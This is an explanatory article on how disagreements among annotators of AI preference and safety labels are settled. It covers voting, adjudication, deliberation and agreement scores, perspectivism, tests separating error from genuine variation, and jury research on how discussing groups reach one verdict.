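# How settling disagreements by discussion changes the preference and safety labels used to train AI

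## What are preference and safety labels, and how are disagreements over them settled?

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn part of their behavior from people's judgments of what the models write. A preference label records which of two or more model responses a person judged better. A safety label is a judgment of whether a prompt, response or conversation is harmful, sometimes given as a severity rating. The people who supply these labels, called annotators, often disagree. Most training methods and test scores need one answer per item, so a project has to turn conflicting labels into a single one, a step researchers call adjudication. Many projects do this through deliberation, in which annotators exchange reasons and may change their answers. The project then keeps whatever they agree on as the consensus label. Psychologists have studied for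 decades how such discussions affect the verdicts of juries and small groups, and much of what they found bears on the data used to train AI systems.

### From a judgment to a trained model

To make a preference label, an annotator reads a prompt and two responses to it, usually from the model in training or a closely related one, and marks the better response. Annotators often also record how strong their preference is. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert's textbook on the method, gives a five-point scale that runs from a strong preference for A, through a tie, to a strong preference for B. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, used an eight-point scale with no tie in its early work, which forced annotators to favor one response. Developers usually discard this detail because the standard training method needs only a "chosen" and a "rejected" response, so a strong preference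 and a near tie end up recorded the same way. Both responses may also be wrong, since the label records only which one the annotator judged better.

A developer uses a large collection of such pairs to train a reward model, which learns to score chosen responses higher than rejected ones. The developer then trains the main model to write responses that the reward model scores highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

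Safety labels can be used in the same way. Developers also use both kinds of label to build benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items for comparing models, and to check AI judges, which are language models that grade or label the outputs of other models. Lambert notes in *Lecture 7* of his course on the subject that AI judges make scoring cheap, but that benchmarks still need human labels as a reference.

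Annotators rely on written instructions as well as their own taste. The developer and its data vendor agree on these instructions, which set priorities and cover corner cases, before labeling begins. OpenAI published the instructions for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, in 2022, but labs normally keep such documents private. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether a finished model reflects the instructions its annotators received, a gap that Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, regards as largely unaudited.

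### How much human labeling remains

A language model can also compare responses. Developers show it two responses and ask which is better, often according to a set of written principles. Anthropic used this approach at scale in 2022 under the name Constitutional AI. According to Lambert, AI feedback has since become the default. Cost is an obvious reason, since he estimates that a human preference label costs $1 to $10 or more and a model's costs less than a cent. Yet he also reports that the leading labs treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage. Nobody outside those labs knows the exact mix of human and AI feedback used to train the latest models.

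Anthropic's documents describe roles for a written constitution, AI models and human workers. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write in *Claude's Constitution* that this long statement of the values the company intends for the model "plays a crucial role in our training process". Anthropic (2026) says the later training of Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September, aimed to align the model's behavior with that document. The company lists text from other models among the training data and uses another Claude model to grade answers in its test of political even-handedness. It also hires workers through data platforms for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing", according to the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, an earlier model, in a passage that ConductAtlas reproduces. Anthropic states in its notice on model training that human reviewers evaluate multiple responses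 for quality, helpfulness, safety and accuracy.

Spending on human judgment is large and growing. Mercor, which supplies professionals to AI developers, took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from makers of foundation models. These figures come from *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), which relays a report by The Information and names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as Mercor customers. Recruiters advertise $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026).

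Only some of this money buys preference labels. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) describes a Mercor project in which several hundred people wrote questions, ideal answers and then a rubric, which is a detailed list of criteria for a good answer. An AI judge can apply a rubric to any number of responses. If two lawyers settle a disagreement over one criterion between themselves, their decision affects every response the judge grades with that rubric.

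A chapter summary from the technical publisher Manning describes hybrid pipelines that send hard or sensitive cases to people and leave the bulk of the labeling to AI. If this is the usual arrangement, human annotators now see fewer items, but they are likely to disagree about a larger share of them.

### Five ways to settle a disagreement

Suppose three annotators rate a chatbot's joke about a wedding custom. Two mark it harmless, but the third marks it harmful because one word in it is a slur where she grew up.

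A majority vote labels the joke harmless. Voting takes little effort and keeps the judgments independent, because the annotators don't hear each other's views. But it discards the third annotator's label, and nobody asks for her reason. The final label also doesn't show whether the vote was two to one or unanimous. These losses don't cancel out over a whole dataset. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) points to research showing that a vote always drops the less popular opinion, which pushes the labels further from the average view of the population.

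A senior adjudicator, someone with more training or authority, can side with the third annotator against the other two, making the minority judgment the label. This is useful when judging an item requires knowledge that most annotators lack. But the label then depends on one person, whose blind spots affect every item they decide. The record of the disagreement is also lost unless the project stores the annotators' first answers.

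If the three of them talk, the third annotator can tell the other two about the word. That is the best argument for deliberation, because neither a vote nor a coin would have given them the information. But a file that holds only the consensus label gives no hint whether two people learned something or one person got tired of arguing. The practice is very ordinary. Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026), in *The Consensus Trap*, reviewed 346 papers on data annotation and object strongly to the habit of treating disagreement as noise. They settled their own disagreements over which papers to include by team discussion until they reached consensus. (They do favor deliberation for labels as well, provided that the reasons survive as data.)

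A project may instead rewrite its guidelines, for example by adding a rule that a joke containing a slur in any dialect counts as harmful, and then relabel the affected items. The new rule preserves the third annotator's point and applies it to jokes she never saw. It also keeps later disagreements from appearing, since an annotator who thinks the rule is wrong will mostly follow it anyway. Commercial projects do this almost by default. Lambert describes a typical contract of about $500,000 in which data arrives in weekly batches over six weeks, the first weeks are for calibration, and the buyer expects to throw out more of the early batches than of the later ones.

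The last option is to discard the item, which favors nobody's view and makes the remaining data look cleaner. But the items people disagree on tend to lie near the boundary between harmful and harmless, so discarding them leaves fewer borderline cases to train on, and a benchmark built from the remaining data will be easier than the cases that arise in real use.

### One protocol, step by step

Real projects combine these methods. *SAFETUTORS* (Hazra, Ghuku and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for AI tutors in mathematics, physics and chemistry. Safety here mostly means avoiding harm to learning. For example, if a student solving 3x + 5 = 20 asks whether x is 2, a tutor that replies with the full solution has failed. Each test item is a student's question, or a longer conversation, designed to elicit a response that falls into one of eleven categories of risk. The researchers generated the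 items automatically and used a language model to filter them. Human annotators then checked whether the items in a sample were sound.

Some of the convergence happened before the main labeling began. Annotators read the guidelines, studied three worked examples per category and labeled a pilot set. Each group then discussed its disagreements to align its reading of the categories. Only annotators who matched the researchers' answer key on at least 80% of the pilot set continued. There was also a ten-item qualification test, which nine of the 33 crowd workers failed.

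In the first stage, six undergraduates, two per subject, judged whether each question was scientifically well formed and realistic. Two students labeled each item separately. When they disagreed, they discussed the item live, and if they still could not agree, a senior learning sciences researcher decided the label.

The second stage checked whether each item belonged to its risk category. Three doctoral students with teaching experience labelled items "aligned", "misaligned" or "borderline". As before, they discussed disagreements first, and the senior researcher settled any that remained. Only 30% of the items got a second reader, so no disagreement could be found on the other 70%.

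For the third stage the team recruited 24 workers through Prolific, an online platform for paid research participants. Three workers judged each item as "aligned", "not aligned" or "unsure", without discussing it, and the majority decided. With three people and three options, a vote fails only if each person picks a different one. This happened on 152 of 3,600 items, or 4.2%, and the senior researcher settled them. (The base of that percentage is uncertain. Twenty-four workers with 150 items each would produce 3,600 judgments, enough for three votes on only 1,200 items, in which case the share would be nearer 13%.)

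The 4.2% excludes every two-to-one split. In one published example, a student asks the tutor, "Can you check if my reasoning is correct?" The item's assigned category covers tutors who weaken a student's habit of checking his or her own work. Two workers rejected the category and one accepted it, so the final label was "not aligned". The worker who accepted it had a reasonable case, since a student who asks the tutor to check is at least inviting it to take over the checking. The vote settled the label without anyone having to answer that argument.

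Finally, the senior researcher reviewed 57 items, out of 1,500, that had passed the first stage and failed the second, then removed 21 as faulty and kept 36 with a metadata flag showing that they straddled categories. Under the written protocol, the finished benchmark records disagreement only through that flag.

The grading of the tutors used similar methods. Three language models acted as judges and voted on whether each response was harmful. To check the judges, two doctoral students labeled 900 responses and 300 conversations and resolved their differences by discussion.

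### What an agreement score measures

Projects that collect several labels per item usually publish a figure for inter-annotator agreement: how often annotators give the same label to the same item, with a correction for the matches that chance alone would produce. The common measure for two annotators is Cohen's kappa,

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the share of items on which they agree and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by luck, given how often each uses each label. Take two annotators who label 100 responses. Each marks 20 as harmful, and they agree on 90. By luck they would both say "harmful" on 4 items (0.2 × 0.2) and both say "harmless" on 64 (0.8 × 0.8), so pₑ is 0.68 and kappa is 0.22 / 0.32, or about 0.69. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to larger groups. In SafeTutors it was 0.82 for the undergraduates,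 0.74 for the doctoral students and 0.69 for the crowd, a decline that Hazra and colleagues attribute to more subjective questions and less training.

A high agreement score is useful because some paid annotators click at random or misread the task, and those who do will not agree much more often than chance. If strangers working separately keep choosing the same label, the instructions are probably clear and another team would probably get similar data. Fleisig and colleagues describe how agreement came to be treated as a guarantee of quality for this reason. High agreement shows that labels are repeatable, but they can still be wrong because two people can make the same mistake. A project can also raise its score by hiring people who think alike or by dropping those who don't, a practice that, according to Munir and colleagues, the standard measures reward.

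All of this depends on the annotators labeling independently. If the pair with a kappa of 0.69 discussed their ten disagreements until none were left, their kappa would rise to 1. It would also be 1 if they had settled each disagreement by tossing a coin, or if the junior annotator had always given way. A score computed after discussion therefore shows only that the procedure produced agreement, as it was designed to, and doesn't measure how clear the items were or how reliable the annotators were.

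Published reports do not always separate agreement before discussion from agreement after it. In *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025) had two experts annotate 640 model-written actions over two rounds. They write that the pair resolved disagreements "through iterative discussions, achieving substantial Inter-Rater Reliability", with a kappa of 0.7073. This wording suggests that the score resulted from the discussions. But kappa would be 1 if the pair had resolved every disagreement, so the score may have been calculated partway through the process, perhaps in the second round after a first discussion. Readers therefore cannot tell how well the experts agreed on their own. SafeTutors more clearly reports its kappas separately from the 91.3% of items with consistent labels after adjudication, though its annotators had also already discussed a pilot round together.

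### Perspectivism

Everything so far assumes that each item has one right label and that annotators can find it more or less reliably. Perspectivism is the view that some disagreements among annotators reflect valid differences that data and models should keep. Fleisig and colleagues contrast it with the longstanding practice of averaging labels to find a ground truth. They argue that some items have no such truth, either because the task leaves too much open or because reasonable people who understand it fully still differ. Perspectivist researchers train models on each annotator's separate labels, or on soft labels, which record the split among annotators (70% harmful, say) instead of a single answer. Some labels are still careless or spam, and a project that no longer uses agreement to find them needs another method, such as control items so clear that no reasonable person could dispute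 them. Most perspectivist papers still measure success against the majority label.

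## When is a disagreement between annotators a mistake, and when is it a difference to keep?

An annotator who marks a response harmful when four colleagues mark it harmless may have misread it, or she may have read it correctly and hold a different view of harm. In *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, Plank (2022) calls the second kind of difference human label variation. The term covers plausible differences among people giving their best judgment and excludes errors such as lapses of attention. Plank preferred "variation" to "disagreement" because "disagreement" implies that two views cannot both hold.

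Whether a disagreement between annotators is a mistake or a difference to keep depends on what the labels are for. A project might want to record the developer's own opinion, a fact about the world, the spread of opinion in some population, or a decision that a representative group has a right to make. A consensus label is better than the labels it replaces if it comes closer to what the project set out to record, so a discussion that improves a label for one of these purposes can make it worse for another.

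### Three roles for an annotator

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles: extension, evidence and authority.

Under extension, annotators stand in for the system's designers and answer as the designers would if they had the time. A designer who thinks a label is wrong can overrule it, because the labels are meant to reflect the designer's view. OpenAI's team took this approach with InstructGPT. They wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, answered annotators' questions about hard cases in a shared chat room, and screened applicants partly by how often they agreed with the researchers.

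Annotators who give evidence know something the designers don't, so the designers have reason to change their minds when the labels contradict their views. The evidence may concern a fact, such as whether a drug dose is correct, or a community's opinion, such as whether people find a word offensive. Coyne places in this category Anthropic's early work, in which crowdworkers largely decided for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant.

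When annotators have authority, their decision settles how the system should behave because of whom they represent, whether or not they have found a correct answer. Coyne compares them to a "mini-legislature". A single annotator lacks this authority, but a group can have it if its members are a random or representative sample of the public and the developer agrees to accept their decision, which developers seldom do explicitly. Coyne argues that the group can be independent even though the developer hires the annotators and writes the questions, since governments also set up agencies that then act independently of them.

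Each role calls for different people, questions and checks:

| Role | Whom to recruit | A question that suits it | Is high agreement a good sign? | Label to keep |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extension | People who judge as the designers do | Which response best fits company policy? | Yes | Usually one answer |
| Evidence about a fact | People with relevant expertise | Is this true, given what you know? | Yes | Usually one answer |
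| Evidence about opinion | A representative sample, or good judges of local opinion | Would most people find this offensive? | No | The split |
| Authority | A random, representative sample | Should the system be able to produce this? | No | Whatever a fair procedure yields, with majority rule as a starting point |

### One prompt under each role

Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *PluriHarms*, had the same 100 people rate 150 prompts for harm from 0 to 100. One prompt that divided them asks which objects the academic literature most often documents in self-harm incidents. Suppose five annotators have to label it harmful or harmless. Three choose harmless and two choose harmful, including one who has volunteered on a crisis line. After ten minutes of discussion, all five agree on harmless.

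In the first case, extension, if the developer wants the model to discuss research on self-harm but never to list means, then the two dissenters were right and the consensus label is an error. Discussion could have prevented the error if someone had remembered the policy. Otherwise, the five annotators were guessing at the developer's opinion when they could have asked. Once the developer answers, the label should follow that answer, though a record of the split would still show where the guidelines are unclear.

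If the label is evidence about a fact, such as whether answering these prompts makes injuries more likely, the crisis volunteer may know the answer and can tell the others. But discussion can also make a majority vote less accurate by making people's judgments less independent. In the setting of the Condorcet jury theorem, if five people each have a 70% chance of being right and judge independently, their majority is right about 84% of the time. If they talk and everyone follows the most confident speaker, who is no better informed than the rest, accuracy falls back to 70%. Discussion therefore improves a factual label when the information it spreads raises accuracy more than the loss of independence lowers it. That seems unlikely when three people without relevant experience talk a volunteer out of her view.

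If the label should report what the community thinks, the best record from this group is the original split, 40% harmful, though five people are far too few for a good estimate of the community's views. The consensus label puts the figure at zero. Discussion damages this kind of data even when everybody argues well, because the annotators were standing in for people who haven't heard the arguments.

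A representative body with authority may discuss and compromise, as legislatures do. There is no independent answer to check its label against, only limits on what counts as a reasonable view of harm. The label is good if the procedure was fair, so it matters whether the two dissenters had a proper chance to speak and agreed freely, and whether the developer could have vetoed the result.

Coyne recommends choosing the annotators' role separately for each kind of question. On drug doses, annotators should provide evidence about facts, and on offensiveness, evidence about opinion. They should have the authority to decide whether a model takes sides in a political controversy. Tone can be left to the designers, since a company has a legitimate interest in how its product sounds. Mixing these roles carelessly can defeat a project's purpose, as when it recruits a representative pool and then drops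 the people who disagree with its designers. The same happens when a project pays for a diverse pool to learn the range of opinion, then has the annotators discuss each item until they agree on a single label.

One weakness of the scheme is that people who disagree about whether a prompt is harmful often also disagree about what kind of question that is. One annotator may think the self-harm prompt has a factual answer that clinicians could supply, while another thinks the answer depends on how much risk a society should accept in return for open information. Coyne's framework doesn't settle which kind of question it is, but a project has to decide that before calling either annotator mistaken.

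### Rules or personal judgment

When projects write their annotation guidelines, they usually decide, knowingly or not, whether a disagreement will count as a mistake. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, separate prescriptive guidelines, which ask every annotator to apply one stated belief, from descriptive guidelines, which invite personal judgment. Prescriptive guidelines suit projects that want to extend one belief to new cases, and descriptive ones suit surveys of opinion. Under prescriptive guidelines, a disagreement means that somebody misapplied a rule or that the rule has a gap. Under descriptive guidelines, it may be a difference of opinion that the project wanted to find or just a careless answer, and an agreement score can't distinguish the two.

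To test how much guidelines matter, Röttger and colleagues randomly assigned 60 annotators to three groups of 20 and had them all label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The first group said whether they personally felt each post was hateful. They agreed 73.9% of the time on average, but their kappa was only 0.20 because chance alone would have produced about 67% agreement. The second group followed detailed rules and agreed 93.7% of the time, with a kappa of 0.78. The third group answered the same question as the second but had only a short definition of hate speech. They agreed 72.5% of the time, with a kappa of 0.15.

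Giving annotators the short definition made no difference. They seem to have relied on their own views, although the question discouraged that. Many datasets were probably made this way, and their labels are neither a proper survey of opinion nor a consistent application of one policy.

The detailed rules hid differences of opinion, which random assignment should have spread evenly across the groups. Discussion can also raise agreement, but rules leave a text that other people can read and dispute if the project publishes it. After a discussion, only the participants may know what understanding they reached. One drawback of rules is that whoever writes them decides which belief the labels will follow before any annotator has seen an item.

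### Variation as an end in itself

Researchers who stopped treating variation among annotators as noise at first valued it as a signal that models could learn from. In *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025) argue for treating it as an end in itself (*Selbstzweck* in German). If variation mattered only because it improved a model's scores, a developer could drop it whenever it didn't. Xu and colleagues hold that variation in preference labels embodies the plurality of human values, and that language models now influence people's decisions and political beliefs. They therefore argue that datasets should preserve that plurality by design, whatever the effect on scores.

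They accept that some settings need a single decision and cite courts as an example. Judges who cannot agree issue one binding ruling by majority and publish the dissenting opinions, which can be used in later legal reasoning. The self-harm prompt would similarly be labeled "harmless", with the crisis volunteer's reasons attached.

This argument is convincing where annotators speak for a population, whether as a sample of its opinion or as its representatives. It is much weaker for questions about drug doses, or for a company that wants its own policy applied. Xu and colleagues also limit it to legitimate variation, which excludes errors such as misclicks. They cite research that found disagreement in more than 30% of the examples in two preference datasets and attributed under a quarter of those cases to pure error. But they concede in an appendix that reliably separating error from variation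 is still hard, and a project can apply the argument only as far as it can tell the two apart.

### The case that much dissent is noise

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that the debate over preserving dissent overlooks whether annotators had a preference at all. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people answer questions on which they have no opinion, and may answer differently some months later. People also form judgments on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind. If many labels arise this way, a soft label preserves a meaningless split. Discussion would not fix these labels either, because annotators without a view could adopt someone else's.

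The best evidence in the paper comes from repeated items. In PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot responses, one annotator scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The researchers examined 44 cases in which someone had given the same response scores at least 15 points apart. They judged that 25 reflected no real preference. Another 14 involved competing considerations that the person seemed to weigh differently each time, such as whether a noncommittal answer about a celebrity was balanced or evasive. These judgments depend on the researchers' sense of what a person could plausibly care about. And because they picked the 44 cases for being inconsistent, the proportions don't show how common noise is in the whole dataset.

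The paper's most striking claim is that removing high-inconsistency annotators flips the majority harm label on 18.6% of prompts. The prompts are those of PluriHarms, which nobody rated twice, so the researchers measured inconsistency indirectly. They sorted the prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated for each annotator and theme

inconsistency = (variance of the person's ratings within the theme) / (average variance of equally many of that person's ratings drawn at random).

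A value well below 1 counts as consistent. An annotator who reacts mainly to the topic might score nearly every self-harm prompt around 95 and nearly every privacy prompt around 30, while a colleague looks at how dangerous each request is and uses the whole scale within both themes. The measure would classify the first annotator as consistent and the more discriminating colleague as inconsistent. This is a serious problem here because Li and colleagues generated the prompts to range from benign to plainly harmful, so a careful reader's ratings should vary within a theme.

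The figure doesn't match the claim either. Ghafouri and colleagues split the annotators at the median for consistency, repeatedly drew five raters, and took a majority vote after splitting the rating scale at 50. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the label on 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%), and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. The published percentage probably comes from adding these to get 28, or 18.7%, but a filter that removes inconsistent annotators would change only the 17. The reported shift of 13 points in mean ratings is also the gap between the two halves, so removing one half would move the overall average by only about half as much.

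Some of the 17 labels might have flipped however the annotators were divided. Li and colleagues deliberately placed 64% of their prompts at the three middle levels of harm, where one or two raters can change the majority label. Splitting the annotators into random halves would show how many flips to expect by chance.

Ghafouri and colleagues also found that the more consistent half of annotators gave higher harm ratings, and they infer that noise tends to make ratings more permissive. Another explanation is that people who react to a topic may condemn its mild prompts along with its severe ones. If so, the filter would remove the more discerning annotators and make the labels harsher. The paper leaves open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

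Annotators' inconsistency can explain a good deal of the disagreement in preference data, especially over close calls, without any difference in values. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten people compare pairs of chatbot responses, then judge the same pairs again three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. The rate was 73.9% where they had originally called one response much better and 58.6% where they had called it slightly better. Two people with identical tastes who were this inconsistent would agree with each other only about 68% of the time.

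### Same words, different labels

*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) gives evidence for the opposite view by reanalyzing HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 social media posts. Three crowdworkers labeled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal, and highlighted the words that justified their choice. In 42.6% of the contested posts in the test set, all three workers found the post objectionable but disagreed about whether it was hateful or merely offensive.

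If carelessness caused these splits, workers who chose different labels should have highlighted different words. Muhumuza and colleagues measured overlap by dividing the number of words both workers highlighted by the number that at least one of them highlighted. If one worker highlights four words and another five, with three in common, the overlap is 3/6 = 0.5. The average was 0.586 for pairs who chose different labels and 0.568 for pairs who chose the same one. That difference is well within chance (p = 0.770), and the researchers don't count it as evidence of differing values. They put more weight on the fact that overlap exceeded one half in 58.2% of the pairs with different labels, and that some of those pairs highlighted exactly the same words. These workers apparently focused on the same passage but drew the line between offensive and hateful in different places.

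With three annotators per post, though, a two-to-one split could still come from one person's mistake. The dataset has no demographic information, so nobody can tell whether the thresholds follow cultural background or personal habit. Highlights are also a weak test of attention, since a slur stands out even to someone skimming. The different thresholds may also result from unclear guidelines. Röttger and colleagues' detailed rules removed most of the disagreement over a similar question, and a clearer line between "hateful" and "offensive" might do the same here. The project should remove that disagreement if it wants one policy, and keep it if it wants a record of where people draw the line.

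### Tests that help separate error from difference

The simplest test is to show annotators some of the same items again. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar pairs of model responses were. They agreed only weakly with one another about overall similarity, with a Krippendorff's alpha (an agreement measure related to kappa) of 0.373. But each person's ratings stayed stable when they saw pairs again after a long delay, in reverse order. This suggests real differences in how people judge similarity.

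In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), three annotators scored texts for subjectivity, and their scores were at most weakly correlated at first. When two of them rescored 250 texts, their new scores correlated with each other at 0.678, more strongly than with their own old scores (0.579 and 0.419). Scores also changed most on the texts with the widest initial gaps. Keeping the first round as a record of diverse perspectives would therefore have preserved mostly unstable scoring.

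Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items in between. They calculate that repeating 5% adds $250 to the cost of a $5,000 job. But a person who misunderstands a rule in the same way every time will look perfectly reliable. A project can catch some of these cases by asking the question in a different format. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 students rate responses one at a time and also choose between them in pairs, using 720 items from Anthropic's preference data. Items that produced strong disagreement in one format mostly didn't in the other, with an overlap of 0.25. Some of this is due to chance, since each item had two annotators. Still, a dispute that disappears when the format changes is unlikely to be a deep conflict of values.

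Asking annotators to explain their labels makes it easier to tell mistakes from real differences. For *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024), four annotators judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, on 500 items where earlier annotators had disagreed. They wrote a one-sentence reason for every label. At least a month later, they saw everyone's reasons, including their own, with names removed, and marked which ones made sense, without having to agree. The researchers counted a label as an error only if nobody who had given it still thought their own reason made sense.

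Annotators upheld 88.6% of their own reasons, but 37.6% of the items contained at least one error by this definition. On an item about Jesuits in Asia, one annotator had defended a label by referring to a speaker who "does not understand". On rereading, that annotator and the other three all rejected the reason. Removing the errors reduced the average number of different labels per item from 1.76 to 1.50, so much of the variation was not error. A weakness of the method is that annotators reread their own reasons alongside everyone else's, and some may have given up a defensible view because it looked odd beside the others. In one case, an annotator rejected her own reason although two of her colleagues accepted it.

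When a project has prescriptive guidelines, annotators can give a shorter reason for each label. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes that they record which guideline they applied to each item. If two annotators disagree and cite different guidelines, they have found an ambiguity for the guideline writers to fix. If they cite the same one, they are interpreting either the guideline or the item differently.

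Annotators' reasons are worth collecting even when their labels match. In about 13% of the data in *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023), annotators who chose the same label had understood the text differently. Two people might both label the self-harm prompt harmful, one because she thinks the answer would endanger the person asking and the other because he thinks chatbots shouldn't discuss the subject. They would disagree about a prompt that asks how to recognize the signs of self-harm in a friend.

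## How does a discussing group turn a split into one answer?

Juries that start divided usually reach the verdict most jurors favored before they began talking. A labeling group that has to agree on one answer faces much the same task.

### The pull of the first majority

For *The American Jury* (1966), Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel interviewed former jurors from 225 trials and reconstructed each jury's first vote. The side with the majority on that vote won more than 90% of the time. In *Jury Decision Making* (2001), Devine, Clayton and colleagues rank this result among the most widely replicated in the field. Kalven and Zeisel concluded that discussion matters little because "the outcome is pre-determined".

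*A Jury of One* (Waters and Hans, 2009) found much the same pattern in questionnaires from 3,497 jurors in felony trials in Los Angeles, the Phoenix area, the Bronx and Washington, D.C. Juries convicted 89% of the time when a large majority (at least eight of twelve, say) first favored conviction, and acquitted 87% of the time when a similar majority first favored acquittal. Even so, 24% of jurors said they had changed their minds during deliberation.

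A majority can win without pressuring anyone. If eight jurors find the prosecution convincing, its evidence is probably fairly strong, and going over it again may convince the other four. In *Evidence of Herding and Stubbornness in Jury Deliberations*, Burghardt, Rand and Girvan (2017) fitted rival models to jury votes from several states to try to separate influence from independent agreement. They found signs that jurors follow one another and also that they resist changing their votes. Such models work from overall voting patterns, so they can't show why a particular juror changed sides.

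A jury's initial majority loses in about one trial in ten. Devine and colleagues think the style of discussion is a likely reason. Some juries vote first and then argue for their positions, which researchers call verdict-driven deliberation. Others go through the evidence before anyone commits to a side. Voting first probably creates factions quickly and puts growing pressure on the smaller one, whereas starting with the evidence gives jurors who share an unpopular view a chance to discover one another. Annotators who meet to resolve a disagreement start in the same position as a verdict-driven jury, because they have already recorded conflicting labels.

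### Social decision schemes

In 1973 the psychologist James Davis introduced the social decision scheme, a table giving the probability of each group verdict for each initial split of opinion. Researchers can fill in the table by watching real groups, or they can assume a table and compare the verdicts it would produce with those that groups actually reach. Majority vote is the simplest scheme, since the larger side wins with probability 1.

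When groups decide by majority vote, a view held by 30% of annotators is less likely to become the label in larger groups. Suppose 30% of a large pool of annotators would label a certain response "unsafe", and a project draws groups from the pool at random. In a group of three, the chance that all three say "unsafe" is 0.3³, or 2.7%, and the chance that exactly two do is 3 × 0.3² × 0.7, or 18.9%. A majority vote therefore yields "unsafe" in 21.6% of groups of three. This falls to 16.3% for groups of five and 3.9% for groups of twelve, which need seven votes for a majority. Another 7.9% of the groups of twelve split six to six and have no majority.

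The groups of three now discuss their answers. The table below gives the chance that each initial split ends in "unsafe" under four schemes, and the last row gives the overall result.

| Initial split | Share of groups | Majority vote | Any lone dissenter wins 10% | Lone "unsafe" wins 25%, lone "safe" 5% | Lone "unsafe" wins 5%, lone "safe" 25% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 unsafe | 2.7% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
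| 2 unsafe, 1 safe | 18.9% | 100% | 90% | 95% | 75% |
| 1 unsafe, 2 safe | 44.1% | 0% | 10% | 25% | 5% |
| 3 safe | 34.3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Groups that end at "unsafe" | | 21.6% | 24.1% | 31.7% | 19.1% |

If every lone dissenter has a 10% chance of winning the others over, the share of "unsafe" labels rises from 21.6% to 24.1%, because lone "unsafe" dissenters are more than twice as common as lone "safe" ones. A lone dissenter would have to win a third of the time for the share to match the 30% of annotators who hold the "unsafe" view. Picking one of the group's three labels at random would give the same result.

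The last two columns matter more for training data. On 10,000 responses like this one, a project would record about 3,170 "unsafe" labels if annotators who were alone in choosing "unsafe" were more persuasive than those alone in choosing "safe", and about 1,910 if the reverse were true. The annotators' initial judgments would be identical in both cases, but anyone who saw only the consensus labels might conclude that the two projects had hired people with different standards.

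These schemes count how many members hold each view and ignore how sure they are. *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* (2021) compared the decisions of real groups with simulated votes. Votes weighted by each member's confidence described the real groups well, so one annotator who is certain may outweigh two who are guessing.

### The advantage of arguing for acquittal

In a 1988 review of mock-jury experiments, in which volunteers decide a simulated case, Robert MacCoun and Norbert Kerr found that in criminal cases a lone juror or small faction favoring acquittal is more likely to prevail than one of the same size favoring conviction. The likely cause is the rule that jurors must acquit if they have a reasonable doubt, because raising one such doubt is easier than removing them all. The advantage disappeared when MacCoun and Kerr had mock jurors apply the lower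 standard of proof used in civil cases.

Evidence from real juries is less clear. Laboratory juries without a two-thirds majority at the start mostly acquit or fail to reach a verdict, but Devine, Olafson and colleagues (2004), in *Explaining Jury Verdicts*, did not find the same leniency in actual trials. Kerr and MacCoun (2012), in *Is the Leniency Asymmetry Really Dead?*, replied that the field studies had coded their data in a way that could hide the effect. When they corrected for this in three studies, they found the leniency again, though it was weaker. They suggest that real trials more often have lopsided evidence, which leaves less room for either faction to persuade the other.

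The jurors whom Waters and Hans surveyed fit both accounts. Large initial majorities won about equally often whether they favored conviction or acquittal. But jurors who privately disagreed with the majority were much more willing to block a verdict if they favored acquittal. Of the 167 who favored acquittal, 59 (35%) held out until the jury hung (ended without a verdict), compared with 23 of the 184 who favored conviction (12.5%).

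Annotation guidelines often contain something like a standard of proof. A rule such as "if in doubt, mark it harmful" would give a lone "unsafe" annotator the advantage that a juror who favors acquittal has in a criminal trial. A rule to mark a response unsafe only when the harm is clear would favor a lone "safe" annotator instead. This follows from the same reasoning, though no jury study tests it. A project that writes either rule could be choosing between the last two columns of the table without noticing.

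### Requiring unanimity

Experiments summarized in a 2001 review by Devine and colleagues suggest that requiring unanimity changes a jury's discussion more than its verdict. In one study, juries that had to be unanimous disagreed more openly and shared more information. They also took longer and hung more often when the majority favored guilt. Several other comparisons found that the rule made no difference to verdicts or conviction rates, even though it ought to protect a minority by preventing the majority from ending the discussion with a vote.

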